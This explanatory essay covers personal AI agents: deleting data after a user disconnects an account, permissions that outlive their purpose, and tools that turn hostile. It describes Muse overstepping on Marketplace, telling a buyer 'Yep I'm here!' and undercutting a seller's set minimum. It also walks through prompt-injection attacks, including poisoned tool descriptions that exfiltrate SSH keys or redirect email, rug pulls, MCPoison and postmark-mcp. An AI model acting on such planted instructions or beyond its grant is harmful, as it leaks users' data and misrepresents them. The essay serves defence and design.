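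These rates include lucky guesses, and a detail such as relationship status is easy to guess. The test also covered what people typed into chats, not mail from a disconnected account. Before the final deletion, questions about one detail at a time revealed about 21 percentage points more of the details than the products' memory pages showed, so Ana could miss some if she deleted entries by hand from those pages.

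In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a private code, which a summary repeated, and then deleted the original message. After one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, revealed the code in about two thirds of cases. Each agent had a twin that had never seen the code, and no twin produced it, which rules out guessing. The summary copied its sources word for word, so the test shows that a surviving copy can leak but not how often agents make such copies.

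Summaries written by a model retain fewer secrets. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 cases. The testers could recover about 20 percent of the secrets from the summaries, and deleting only the original made no real difference. When they also deleted, redacted or rewrote the summaries, they recovered none.

Inferred facts are harder to remove because no single record contains them. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long invented conversations, along with ordinary messages that together gave each secret away. One message might name a firm, another the firm's owner and a third the owner's wife. They then deleted the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it. A model given the remaining clues could still answer correctly for 85 to 99 percent of the secrets. Deleting ten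 more messages chosen by a language model lowered this to 39 to 76 percent.

It is harder for an agent to answer when it has to find the clues itself. In one configuration, a model searching its own memory answered correctly for 10 percent of the secrets, compared with 44 percent when the testers gave it the clues. So if Ana asks her agent about Mara's health and it can't answer, the answer may still be in its memory.

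Many users will just tell the agent to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 135 such requests on six memory systems and on models that kept the whole conversation in context. To pass, an agent had to lose the fact, resist trick questions about it, and keep what the user hadn't asked it to forget. No system passed on more than 1.5 percent of the requests. The test is strict, but even on direct questions, the best system had forgotten the fact in only 54 percent of cases. Other systems forgot too much. The memory system LangMem, for example, deleted a user's street address that no request had mentioned.

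In many of these systems, a request to forget does not delete the stored records. For example, Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot agreed, but then mentioned the fact again because the chat history still contained it.

### Deleting everything that came from a message

Ohrimenko proposes deleting a message along with everything the model generated while that message was in its context, then everything it generated from those texts, and so on. Software can apply this rule without judging what a text reveals if it has recorded what was in the model's context each time it generated text.

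Ameur and colleagues enforce the same rule with encryption. Each original message has its own key, and the key to a summary depends on the keys to everything the model was given when it wrote the summary. If the software destroys its ability to compute the key to Mara's email, the email and every text derived from it become unreadable, including copies in old backups. In their tests, an attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none under this scheme.

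The drawback is that the agent also loses texts that had nothing to do with the deleted message. If a user deletes a random share *p* of her messages, a summary written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*.

When *p* is 1 percent, a summary of four messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving, while a summary of a hundred has only a 37 percent chance. Ameur and colleagues measured a similar effect. Deleting 1 percent of messages erased 73 percent of derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but 3.8 percent when it summarized four messages at a time. An agent can rewrite the lost summaries from the remaining messages, but this takes more calls to the model.

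Images present a similar trade-off. In *MemLeak* (2026), tracking which records came from which reduced leakage after deletion from 48.7 to 12 percent. A model that then searched the remaining images for clues reduced leakage to 2 percent, but it flagged 21 percent of those images for removal.

When Ana disconnects a whole mailbox, the share of deleted messages is far above 1 percent. If the agent has been summarizing her mail, calendar, and chats together, strict deletion could wipe out most of its memory. The provider can avoid this by keeping notes from each connected account separate from the start and recording when the agent combines them.

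### Three rules and three cases

A provider could delete everything as soon as Ana disconnects her mail, keep only the data still needed for finished tasks, or keep a sealed record that nobody opens unless there is a dispute. Three cases show where these rules differ. The agent has used Ana's invoices to prepare a tax return, which she has filed. It has read Mara's message. In March, it sent one client's invoice to another client, and Ana discovers this only after disconnecting.

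| Rule | Tax return | Mara's message | Misdirected invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything at once | Ana loses the agent's calculations | The message goes | The evidence goes too |
| Keep what finished tasks need | The calculations stay | The message goes, but the reason for moving the dinner may stay | The evidence probably goes, since the task is over |
| Keep a sealed record | The calculations stay, but Ana can't easily use them | The message stays if the record includes what the agent read | The evidence stays |

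Ana may need the tax calculations for years. In the UK, for example, self-employed people must keep their records for at least five years after the January filing deadline. But that duty is hers, so the exception for a controller's legal obligations doesn't let her provider keep the data for her. The provider should give her a file with the calculations and supporting invoices, then delete its copy.

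The agent has no such need to keep Mara's message. The calendar can show that the dinner moved without including the reason, so the agent should delete both the message and its own note about her recovery.

The misdirected invoice is the best argument against immediate deletion. The email may still be in Ana's sent folder, but only the provider's log can show which instruction the agent was following and whether anyone approved the step. If the agent was at fault, the provider also has a reason to want the log gone. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, Ana can require the provider to keep the data and restrict its use if she needs it for a legal claim and the provider no longer needs it. She can use this right only if she learns of the mistake before the data is deleted.

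The agent's data can be deleted without destroying the audit trail needed to investigate such mistakes, as long as the trail doesn't consist of full copies of everything the agent read. For each action, the trail can instead record the time, the action, the recipient, the permission the agent relied on and a fingerprint of the content, which is a short code computed from the text. Anyone who still has the original text can compute the fingerprint again and show that the agent sent that text. The software should mix in a secret random value when computing the fingerprint, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short message and check the guess.

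This record is still personal data, and it can't explain every mistake. If the agent misread an email that no longer exists anywhere, the fingerprint won't show what the email said. Keeping all the mail for that rare case would expose Mara and everyone else who wrote to Ana, so it is better to keep the full content only for actions that Ana or the provider has already disputed.

### A default for disconnection

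A reasonable default would work as follows:

1. When Ana disconnects her mail, the agent at once stops using what it learned from it. It may still warn her about a deadline or, after telling her, pay a bill it had already found under a separate permission.
2. The provider gives her the files that finished tasks produced and a copy of the record of actions.
3. It deletes the messages, summaries, inferred facts and index entries after seven days, or immediately if she asks. The delay protects her if she disconnected by mistake or someone else did it.
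4. It keeps the record of actions for a fixed period, such as a year, where the agent's model can't read it. Different limits may apply to bank data.
5. It asks every company that received the data to erase it, and shows her the replies.

The provider can carry out the first four steps on its own computers and test the result with planted secrets, as the researchers did. The fifth step depends on other companies. If the expense company replies that it has erased Ana's receipts, neither she nor her agent can check its backups. The settings page should therefore show "erased" only for data in the provider's own stores, and "erasure requested" or "company reports erasure" for data held by other companies.

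## Permissions that outlast the reason they were given

In April, Ana gave her agent access to a hotel-booking account and a shared photo folder so that it could help with her sister's wedding in June. In November the agent can still use both. Ana will probably never disconnect them, because she would have to remember that they are connected and nothing reminds her.

Residual authority is permission that still works after the reason for giving it has gone. Neither the rules for obeying a withdrawal nor a check at the commit point will catch it, since Ana hasn't withdrawn anything. If Tomás, the human bookkeeper, had been booking rooms for the wedding, his authority would have lapsed once he should have realized that the wedding was over. The agent's token for the hotel account has no such condition, because it specifies the access but not the purpose.

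Such permissions accumulate. Suppose Ana approves two standing permissions a month and needs each one for three months, so she needs about six at any time. If she revokes none, her agent will hold 48 after two years, and she will no longer need about 42 of them.

### Matt Robb's keyboard

Late in September 2026, Matt Robb let Muse handle his sales on Facebook Marketplace, including a Logitech keyboard listed for CA$15. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from screenshots that Robb posted. The buyer received a pickup address and said he would come between 8 and 10 p.m. He reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 he got an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and only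 then told Robb what had happened.

Robb said at first that he had not approved sharing the address or accepting the deal, which he called a lowball price. He then went through the records with Meta's team. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech report on the case, he had allowed automatic messages to Marketplace buyers while setting up Muse. Muse had let him choose between one-time and permanent permission, and he had picked "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address, which Robb had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to check with him before accepting a particular offer.

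Mint reports that Meta said Muse had not breached any privacy controls and that the company would make the permission prompt clearer. In a separate error, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. The Los Angeles Times reports that Meta acknowledged this error without further comment.

It is unclear exactly what Robb consented to. He thought he had allowed Muse to answer buyers. But a Marketplace seller can accept an offer, give out his address and say he is at home, all by sending messages. A permission to send messages covers all three, which would explain why Meta found no breach. Most people would distinguish answering a question from agreeing to a sale, since agreeing to a sale can bring a stranger to the seller's home.

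Under agency law, the test would be what a human helper could reasonably have taken Robb to want. By that standard, giving the address to a buyer with an agreed deal was probably within the permission, because Robb had put the address in the template for that purpose. It is doubtful that the permission covered accepting a low offer without asking. Telling a man on the doorstep that Robb was there was outside any permission Robb could have meant to give. The $100 mistake is simpler to judge because it broke a limit Robb had actually set. These judgments depend on an incomplete record, and NDTV Profit cautions that neither the screenshots nor Robb's account independently explains why the agent acted as it did.

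An expiry date would not have helped him much. Meta announced Muse on September 8, so the permission was less than three weeks old when he posted about the sale on September 27. The permission was broader than he intended from the first day, because the setting allowed messages in general and he wanted them only up to the point of a deal.

Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and Muse promised it would. But a promise in the conversation doesn't change an "always allow" setting. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

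### How coding agents store approvals

Outsiders can't inspect how Muse stores "Allow Always". The best evidence on stored approvals comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. They stand in for personal agents here because outsiders can read their source code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied eight of them in *When Consent Outlives Context*. They read the code to find what each agent saves when a user approves an action, then checked their findings by approving an action and varying one detail at a time. Four of the eight save an approval as a rule that allows later actions.

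| Agent | What it saves | What it later allows without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | Any use of that tool |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | That command with any file or option |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | Any command with the same opening, in any project |
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command in the same project |

Of the others, Cline and Continue rely on settings in a configuration file, OpenHands keeps an approval for only one conversation, and Aider saves refusals instead of approvals.

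In Gemini CLI, a user might approve a command that changes who can read or edit one file, `note.txt`. The saved rule names only the command, so it covers every other file too. An approval can be even broader in Goose, where a lasting approval of one command in the shell tool covers every command the shell can run, which includes almost any kind.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how fast this adds up in ordinary use. They took actions that require approval in a fresh installation and counted how many ran without a prompt after earlier harmless tasks. With Goose, all of them did after a single task. With Gemini CLI, 12 percent did after one task, 44 percent after two and 84 percent after 64. With Codex and OpenCode, only 12 and 11 percent did after 64 tasks. Depending on the product, a programmer who approves only sensible requests can therefore end up with an agent that hardly ever asks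 for approval.

In tests on a standard benchmark, approvals left over from earlier legitimate work raised the success rate of attacks by up to 35.1 percentage points.

Narrower rules reduce the danger but don't remove it, because even the exact wording of a command leaves out the circumstances in which the user approved it. Zhang and colleagues suggest saving the relevant circumstances with the approval. If those circumstances changed, the agent would show the user what was different and ask again. They leave open how to decide which circumstances are relevant.

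Personal agents are harder to restrict by exact matching because Ana almost never sends the same email twice. If a rule matched the exact text, the agent would have to ask her about almost every message, while a rule allowing it to "send messages" would be about as broad as Goose's. A workable permission for her would probably specify the recipient and the purpose, such as sending receipts to the expense company. The problem also occurs outside coding. Zhang and colleagues cite a flaw in Muse, which Dan Goodin reported in *Ars Technica* in September 2026, that could let an attacker on the user's machine use powers the user had already delegated.

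### Ending a permission with its sub-task

An agent could instead lose each permission as soon as it has finished the step that needed it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a program that does this for coding agents. Portico sits between the model and its tools and follows a contract that someone writes before the task begins. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each extra permission, and what is forbidden throughout.

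In the worked example, the agent has to add a timeout option to one file of a program and carry it through to a second file.

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test, and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read a note about packaging the software. Portico refuses, because nothing in the contract allows it.
3. It requests the second file, which the contract lists as a possible extra. Portico issues handles for reading and editing it. A handle is a reference that works only for one file, one kind of access and one grant.
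4. The agent reads the second file and edits it.
5. The tests pass. Portico cancels the handles and removes them from the options it shows the model.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and Portico refuses it.
7. The agent tries the packaging note again, and Portico refuses that too.

After step 5, the model still has the name of the second file and what it read there, but the name no longer gives it access. The model also can't end or extend a permission by reporting that it has or hasn't finished. Only an event from a trusted source can do that, such as a test that Portico itself ran or a person's decision. To open the file again, the agent needs a new grant, which also requires a new trusted event.

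To isolate the effect of removing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both versions finished the task in all ten of their runs. When the agent later tried to reread something it no longer needed, Portico blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, a live model used a temporary permission properly and then received an instruction to reuse it after it had ended. The reuse would have changed a file, altered a project's version-control data or contacted an outside server. Portico blocked the reuse in all six cases, and the other version blocked it in none.

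Those results follow almost directly from the design, but the amount of work left unfinished is harder to predict. In 185 runs of tasks built to need temporary access, agents under Portico finished 161, while agents with a fixed list of permitted tools finished 180. The agents with the fixed list went outside the contract in about 8 percent of runs, and agents under Portico never did. Agents with no way to request extra access completed only 21 percent of runs.

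The gap was wider in a supplementary test on real software projects, where Portico finished 31 of 42 runs and a version that never removed permissions finished all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the unfinished runs to contracts that ended a permission too early or gave no way to restore it, and to models that did not ask for a new grant. The study did not measure how long the contracts take to write.

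Ana isn't going to write her own permission rules, so her agent provider would have to supply templates for common tasks such as a sale, a trip or a house move. A template for selling Robb's keyboard might let Muse answer questions about the item from the start. Muse would need a second permission to give out the address, available only after Robb accepted a particular offer. Both permissions would end when Marketplace recorded the sale.

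Programmers can run tests to check whether a step is done, but many personal tasks have no such check. In OpenAI's example of the television refund, if access to the shop account had ended on delivery, the dot would have missed the price drop a few weeks later. The better end point for a purchase is the day the return and price-matching periods run out, which the provider's software can set as a date.

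### Ending permissions by default

The earlier example gives a rough comparison of the options. Ana again approves two standing permissions a month, needs each for three months, and never withdraws or renews one.

| When a permission ends | Held after two years | No longer needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48 | 42 | Ana has to remember each one |
| One year after approval | 24 | 18 | It can outlast its purpose by months |
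| After three months without use | 12 | 6 | It never ends if the agent keeps using it |
| When the task ends | 6 | 0 | Someone has to define the end |

A fixed expiry date is the easiest rule to build and explain. The agent, the user and the service can all know the date in advance, and the service can enforce it even if the agent provider's software fails. But the length of the permission is a guess, and a single length for every permission will be too short for Ana's electricity bills and too long for the wedding.

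Since Android 11, released in 2020, Android has taken back sensitive permissions, such as access to location, contacts or the microphone, from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. Background activity generally doesn't prevent this. The app can ask for the permissions again when the user next opens it, and the user can exempt an app from the rule. Google later extended the rule to phones with older versions of Android.

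Personal agents work mostly in the background, so a rule that lets unused permissions lapse has to define whose activity counts as use. Ana's agent sends receipts to the expense tool every Friday. If the agent's activity counts, that permission will never lapse, even if she stopped looking at her expense account a year ago. Counting only Ana's activity may end a permission she still relies on, because the job has run so smoothly that she never had to touch it. A reasonable middle course is to count signs that she still wants the result, such as opening the expense report or approving a payment based on it.

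### The American open-banking rule

Regulators can also set the limit. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule on access to bank data (12 CFR part 1033). Under the rule, a company with a customer's permission to collect her bank data may do so for at most one year after her latest authorization. The company may ask her to renew, but it must stop collecting if she doesn't.

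If the year ends without a renewal, the company also may no longer use or keep the data it already has, unless that data is still reasonably necessary for the service the customer requested. This exception resembles the policy of keeping what finished tasks need, and it raises the same question of who decides what is necessary.

Revocation has the same effect on stored data. The company must make revoking as easy as authorizing was, and it may not charge or penalize the customer for it. It must also notify the bank, any intermediary that carried the data, and the other companies it gave the data to. A bank may offer its own way to revoke a company's access, but it must tell the company when the customer uses it.

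According to Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026), the rule covers credit cards and ordinary consumer accounts but leaves payments made with the data to separate rules. An American with Ana's arrangement would therefore have a one-year limit on her agent's permission to read her statements, but not on its permission to pay bills.

Nobody can currently count on even that much, because a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, finding that it probably went beyond the agency's powers. The rule remains in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites it. Hill (2026), in *CFPB Sends Open-Banking Rule Redo To White House*, reported on August 5 that the agency had submitted its proposal for clearance. Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* notes that the contents were not yet public,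 and that the agency had earlier asked who should qualify as a customer's authorized representative. The answer could determine whether agent providers get access at all. On September 1, Ward (2026), in *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo*, still described the rewrite as forthcoming.

Ana's bank is in the EU, where payment rules generally require her to reconfirm her identity with the bank at least every 180 days if a company is to keep reading her account. The period was 90 days until 2023, when the EU lengthened it after companies complained that they were losing customers at each renewal.

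### When people click through renewals

The EU's experience suggests that frequent renewals drive some people away. Others will approve every renewal without reading it, as the evidence on approval fatigue indicates, and for them renewal may seem pointless.

An expiry date still does some good, because a permission also ends when Ana ignores the renewal prompt. If she approves half of her renewals by reflex and never opens the rest, half of her forgotten permissions disappear. Even if she approves all of them, her agent has no more access than it would have without an expiry date. The more serious problem is that she may stop paying attention to the prompts. After clicking "yes" to twenty harmless renewals, she may click "yes" to the next prompt, which is for €5,000.

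So the provider should ask rarely, by combining two of the rules. Permissions that neither Ana nor her agent has used for three months expire without a prompt. In the earlier example, every permission would then end by its sixth month, and a yearly renewal prompt would appear only for permissions still in use, such as the bill payments.

The prompt should also report what the agent did with the permission. Robb would have learned nothing new from "Allow Muse to send messages?", but he would probably have looked at the setting if the prompt had read "Muse gave your address to two buyers this month and accepted one offer." The choices should include a narrower permission, and the software should not preselect "keep."

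A lapse can also do harm, for example if Ana is traveling when her agent's permission to pay her electricity bill expires. The agent should tell her a few weeks ahead which jobs will stop, preferably when she is already using it for something else. If she doesn't answer, the provider can suspend the permission for a month before ending it, so she can restore it in one step. During that month the agent doesn't pay the bills, but it tells her about each one that comes due.

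## Tools found to be hostile

Ana still wants her receipts to go to the expense tool every Friday. Her permission is current and will pass every check. Those checks confirm what she has allowed, but not whether the tool's behavior has changed since she allowed it.

A tool can go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different response.

| What has happened | How it might look with the expense tool | What the response has to include |
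|---|---|---|
| Someone built the tool to do harm | A fraudster set up the "expense company" to collect invoices | Permanent removal, and distrust of everything the tool ever returned |
| Someone took over an honest tool | An intruder controls the company's server | A warning to the company, and a possible return after repairs |
| The maker changed the tool after approval | A new version collects whole emails instead of receipts | A comparison with what Ana approved, and a new decision from her |
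| The tool is only faulty | A bug files every receipt twice | Corrected records, and no new passwords unless the bug exposed some |

At first the agent usually can't tell a faulty tool from a hostile one, because a wrong total can come from a bug or from tampering. If it treats a fault as an attack, Ana wastes an afternoon changing passwords and an honest company is accused. Treating an attack as a fault is worse, because the agent will normally retry after a fault, and each retry sends the hostile tool more data.

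### Instructions inside a tool's description

The model reads tool descriptions along with the user's request, so a tool's maker can put instructions in a description that the model may follow as if they came from the user. Ana would probably never see these instructions, because many products show only the tool's name or a short summary.

The security company Invariant Labs made this problem widely known on April 1, 2025, with its *MCP Security Notification*, which calls it tool poisoning. In one of two experiments with the coding agent Cursor, the researchers connected a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also included instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents along in an extra input. Cursor's agent sent the tool a file of the kind that holds credentials for other tools, and a private key for logging in to other computers. Cursor asked the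 user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

In the other experiment, the agent had a trusted email tool as well as the adding tool. The adding tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a different address. The agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a recipient. It didn't need to call the adding tool to do this, so the action log could contain only calls to the trusted email tool.

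Invariant Labs also warned of "rug pulls", in which the maker changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes a later demonstration by the company, in which a tool that offered a fact of the day switched to a description that made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger. Willison advised developers to show users the description at the start and alert them if it changes.

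Approval at installation can't cover later changes, because the maker can still rewrite the text the user approved. If the tool runs on the maker's own server, the maker can rewrite the program too.

### MCPoison and postmark-mcp

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, describes a flaw of this kind, named MCPoison, in Cursor's approval system. Cursor reads a project's tool settings from a file that teams often share through a code repository. Each entry in the file has a name and the command that starts the tool. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once and then tied the approval only to the name.

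Anyone who could edit the shared file could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command. Cursor ran the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project. Charikov and colleagues used this flaw to gain lasting control of a test machine. They reported it to Cursor's developer on July 16, 2025, and a new version was released on July 29. In their tests of that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, required a new approval.

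The first known theft through an MCP server in actual use became public two months later. Koi Security discovered it in postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. The package's publisher had copied Postmark's code and released it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. By Koi's count, fifteen versions worked as promised before version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled.

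Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were using the postmark-mcp package and sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The estimate depends on guesses about how many downloads, which The Hacker News (2025) put at 1,643 in total, led to active use. Koi also wrote that emails had been leaking for months, but this doesn't fit the reported dates. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the publisher uploaded the package on September 15 and the malicious version on September 17. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25, eight days later.

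The dates also affect how to classify the case. If only two days separated the upload from the theft, the developer, who used his real name and had a good reputation, may have planned it from the start. Koi instead wondered what had made him turn on his users. He deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but never explained himself. Copies already installed went on forwarding mail, so Koi advised users to uninstall the package, replace any credentials they had emailed, and search their mail logs for the publisher's address.

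### Checking for changes

The simplest defense is to store a fingerprint of a tool's description when the user approves it. The agent's software recomputes the fingerprint each time it fetches the description, and holds the tool if the fingerprint has changed. Invariant Labs recommended this in its disclosure. Ten days later it released a scanner for poisoned and altered tools, which it describes in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

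A fingerprint shows that a text has changed but not who wrote it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that makers sign their tool definitions as well. The agent's software would check a definition in this order:

1. It verifies the signature with the maker's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the user has approved this version before, it compares the fingerprint of the content with the stored one. A mismatch under the same version number suggests tampering, and the user has to approve again.
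3. If the version is new, it asks the user to approve it.
4. It stores the new version number, fingerprint and permissions.

A stranger would then need to steal Postmark's signing key to pass off a copy as Postmark's own tool. The signature doesn't protect against a dishonest maker, who can sign anything. Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by including a fingerprint of the server's technical contract in the definition, so that changing the contract would require a new version. But the contract typically lists the requests a server accepts and the form of its replies, so a server can follow it exactly while also sending a copy of everything to someone else.

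Software that people install on their own machines is easier to check, because the fingerprint can cover the program as well as its description. The agent keeps running the approved version until someone reviews the next one, but this also delays security fixes.

| What changes | Fingerprint of the description | Fingerprint of the installed program and its start command | Comparing answers to test calls |
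|---|---|---|---|
| The description, as in Invariant Labs' rug pull | Detects it | Detects it only if the description is part of the program | Misses it if the answers stay the same |
| The start command, as in MCPoison | Misses it if the new program keeps the description | Detects it | Detects it only if the answers change |
| One line of code, as in postmark-mcp | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it, unless someone also inspects the delivered email |
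| Code on the maker's own server, with the same answers | Misses it | Has nothing to check | Misses it |

The bottom row shows the most serious gap, and the one that matters for Ana, because her expense tool runs on another company's server. The tool's maker could start selling her invoices without changing the tool's description or its replies.

### Watching what a tool does

Test calls can catch some changes to a tool that don't alter its description. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs when the user first allows the tool. Later, the software sends a random, secret selection of those inputs and compares the new answers with the old ones. If they differ too much, or if two candidate tools match about equally well, it doesn't select a tool.

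The method depends on whether the tests reach the change. If a changed tool answers differently on a share *q* of the inputs, the chance that *m* random tests all miss it is

(1 − *q*)^*m*.

Thirty-two tests have about a 3 percent chance of missing a tool that changes a tenth of its answers, and about a 72 percent chance of missing one that changes one answer in a hundred. They always miss a tool that changes none. *ProbeID* reports the same pattern. Using 32 random tests, the software accepted a substituted tool in 0.6 percent of checks when some test could reveal the difference. It accepted two other substitutes every time, because they matched the original on every test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a tool that leaks data without altering its responses.

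In eleven tests over eleven weeks, seven of 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers began to respond differently without a change in version number. Nothing suggests that the seven were malicious, but their users got no notice of the change.

Another approach is to compare a tool's recent conduct with its past conduct. In *MCPShield* (2026), a language model reviews summaries of earlier and later calls and scores the difference from 1 to 5. The model is told that change alone isn't malicious and that high scores are for conduct that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. This can catch an attack that becomes visible only after many calls. But it can only detect what the summaries contain, and they would not include a blind copy that a server adds to an outgoing email.

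An agent should compare each version of a tool with the version the user approved. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes gradual drift, in which each update looks harmless but together the updates turn a benign tool into a malicious one. An agent that compares each version only with the previous one will accept every update.

Zhou and Zhang suggest a written effect contract for each tool, stating which resources it may access and who may receive the data. If a tool starts forwarding data to another company, the contract has changed even if the tool's name and inputs haven't, and someone should decide whether the user's grant still covers it. For a tool on the user's own machine, software can help enforce the contract by blocking connections to unlisted addresses. Such blocking would probably have missed postmark-mcp, which sent its copies as ordinary email through the mail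 service it was supposed to use, so the evidence was in the mail logs.

### What the current MCP specification does

Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, identifies the July 28, 2026 version of MCP as the latest. The previous version, from November 2025, let servers send a notice when their list of tools changed. A post on Cursor's user forum, *MCP*, points out that the agent's software should then fetch the list again. That keeps the list up to date, but a hostile server can change its tools without sending the notice. An agent that does fetch the new list may also load a poisoned tool description straight into the model.

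In the July version of the Model Context Protocol, a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so an agent provider could compare the lists that different users receive and treat a mismatch as a warning. The agent's software may also reuse a stored list for as long as the server allows, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Neither change requires the software to get new approval when a tool's description changes. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that the protocol's security interest group still listed tool identity and changes in running tools as open problems.

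Products can do more than the protocol requires, as Cursor did after MCPoison. But *MCP-38* reported in March 2026 that MCP clients, the programs that connect agents to tools, did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

### How often models obey a hostile tool

*When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested eight models on 32 cases and ran every case five times. Each case put a poisoned tool among the agent's other tools, and a script then checked the test machine for traces of the attack. The figures below are for attacks designed to make the agent run a command.

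| Model | Attack succeeded | User's own task completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 97% |
| QwQ 32B | 64% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 99% |

The right-hand column may be more worrying for users, because the agents nearly always finished the job they had been given, so a user checking the result would have seen nothing wrong. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Qwen3's result shows that a model can do the user's work without obeying the tool.

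In an experiment in *ProbeID*, a hostile tool with a copied description returned altered answers but gave the agent no instructions. The altered data affected 15 of 16 tasks. Checking the tools' behavior beforehand reduced this to 9 and did not change the agent's task success rate.

Attacks like those researchers have published seem to be rare so far. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers in the official public MCP registry and detected no hidden instructions in tool descriptions. The scan looked for known patterns, so it would have missed disguised instructions, and it did not check what live servers were sending.

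### What to do once a tool is suspect

If a check does raise an alarm, the agent and its provider should respond in the following order.

1. Stop every call to the tool, including scheduled calls, automatic retries and calls by sub-agents. Each one may send more data. How much suspicion is enough depends on what a needless pause would cost.
2. Quarantine the tool. The provider's software removes its description and stored answers from what the model reads, since Invariant Labs' adding tool could redirect email without a single call. If the tool runs on the user's machine, the software also ends its process. It keeps a sealed copy of the description, the program and the logs as evidence.
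3. Stop trusting what the tool has already returned, along with every summary, memory and planned action based on it. This goes back to the last date on which the tool was known to be sound, or to its first use if there is no such date. The records of origin that make thorough deletion possible are useful here too.
4. Replace any credentials the tool could have seen. This has to come after the quarantine, or the new ones may leak as well. The user should reach each service through an address or app she already trusts, and from a different device if the tool ran on her computer. She should also cancel the old credentials, which may take some time to stop working.
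5. Find out what was sent, using the agent's record of its calls and the logs of the services involved. The tool's own account is worth little. Nobody can call the data back, but the user needs to know whom to warn.
6. Give the user a full account that separates what is certain from what is only suspected. She should already have had a one-line notice when the calls stopped, because replacing credentials requires her help.
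7. Report the tool to the registry that lists it, with its exact name, version, fingerprints and the relevant times. Other people may still be using it. The report should contain none of the user's data.

The provider's software should carry out the first two steps without relying on the model, because the hostile text may have led it to treat the tool as safe. The provider can let the model trigger a quarantine, but only the user or the provider's reviewers should be able to lift it.

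### Repair instructions, probing and retaliation

A suspect tool may return an error message with instructions, such as signing in again at a certain link or installing an update. The agent should not follow them. If the tool is hostile, whoever controls it wrote those instructions, and signing in again would give that person new credentials. An honest maker can publish the same instructions on its own website, where the user can find them independently.

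The agent also shouldn't call the tool again to see whether it misbehaves. A test call usually carries the user's token, and the response may contain more instructions for the model. The call can also alert an attacker, who could make the tool behave well until the suspicion passes. Even a good response would prove little. Routine tests like those in *ProbeID* are different because they begin before any suspicion, and the provider can run them from an isolated test account. The provider's security staff can also use such an account to study a quarantined tool.

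Retaliation would mean flooding the tool's server, breaking into it to delete the stolen data, or feeding it false records. The user never authorized any of that, and breaking in could expose her to liability under anti-hacking law. Retaliation could also harm an honest company whose server an intruder has taken over, and may destroy evidence the company needs.

### Ana's expense tool

On Friday, October 16, just before the weekly collection, the agent provider's software fetches the expense tool's description and finds that it no longer matches the fingerprint from February. In the new description, the tool requests the whole email along with each receipt. The provider's connection log also shows that the tool moved to a different host on October 2, which nobody noticed at the time. Both changes could have been made without malicious intent.

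The software stops collecting receipts, which leaves eleven in Ana's mailbox, and it doesn't show the model the tool's new description. A short notice tells Ana that her receipts are on hold because the tool has changed. She loses nothing yet, because she can upload them by hand if she needs a report.

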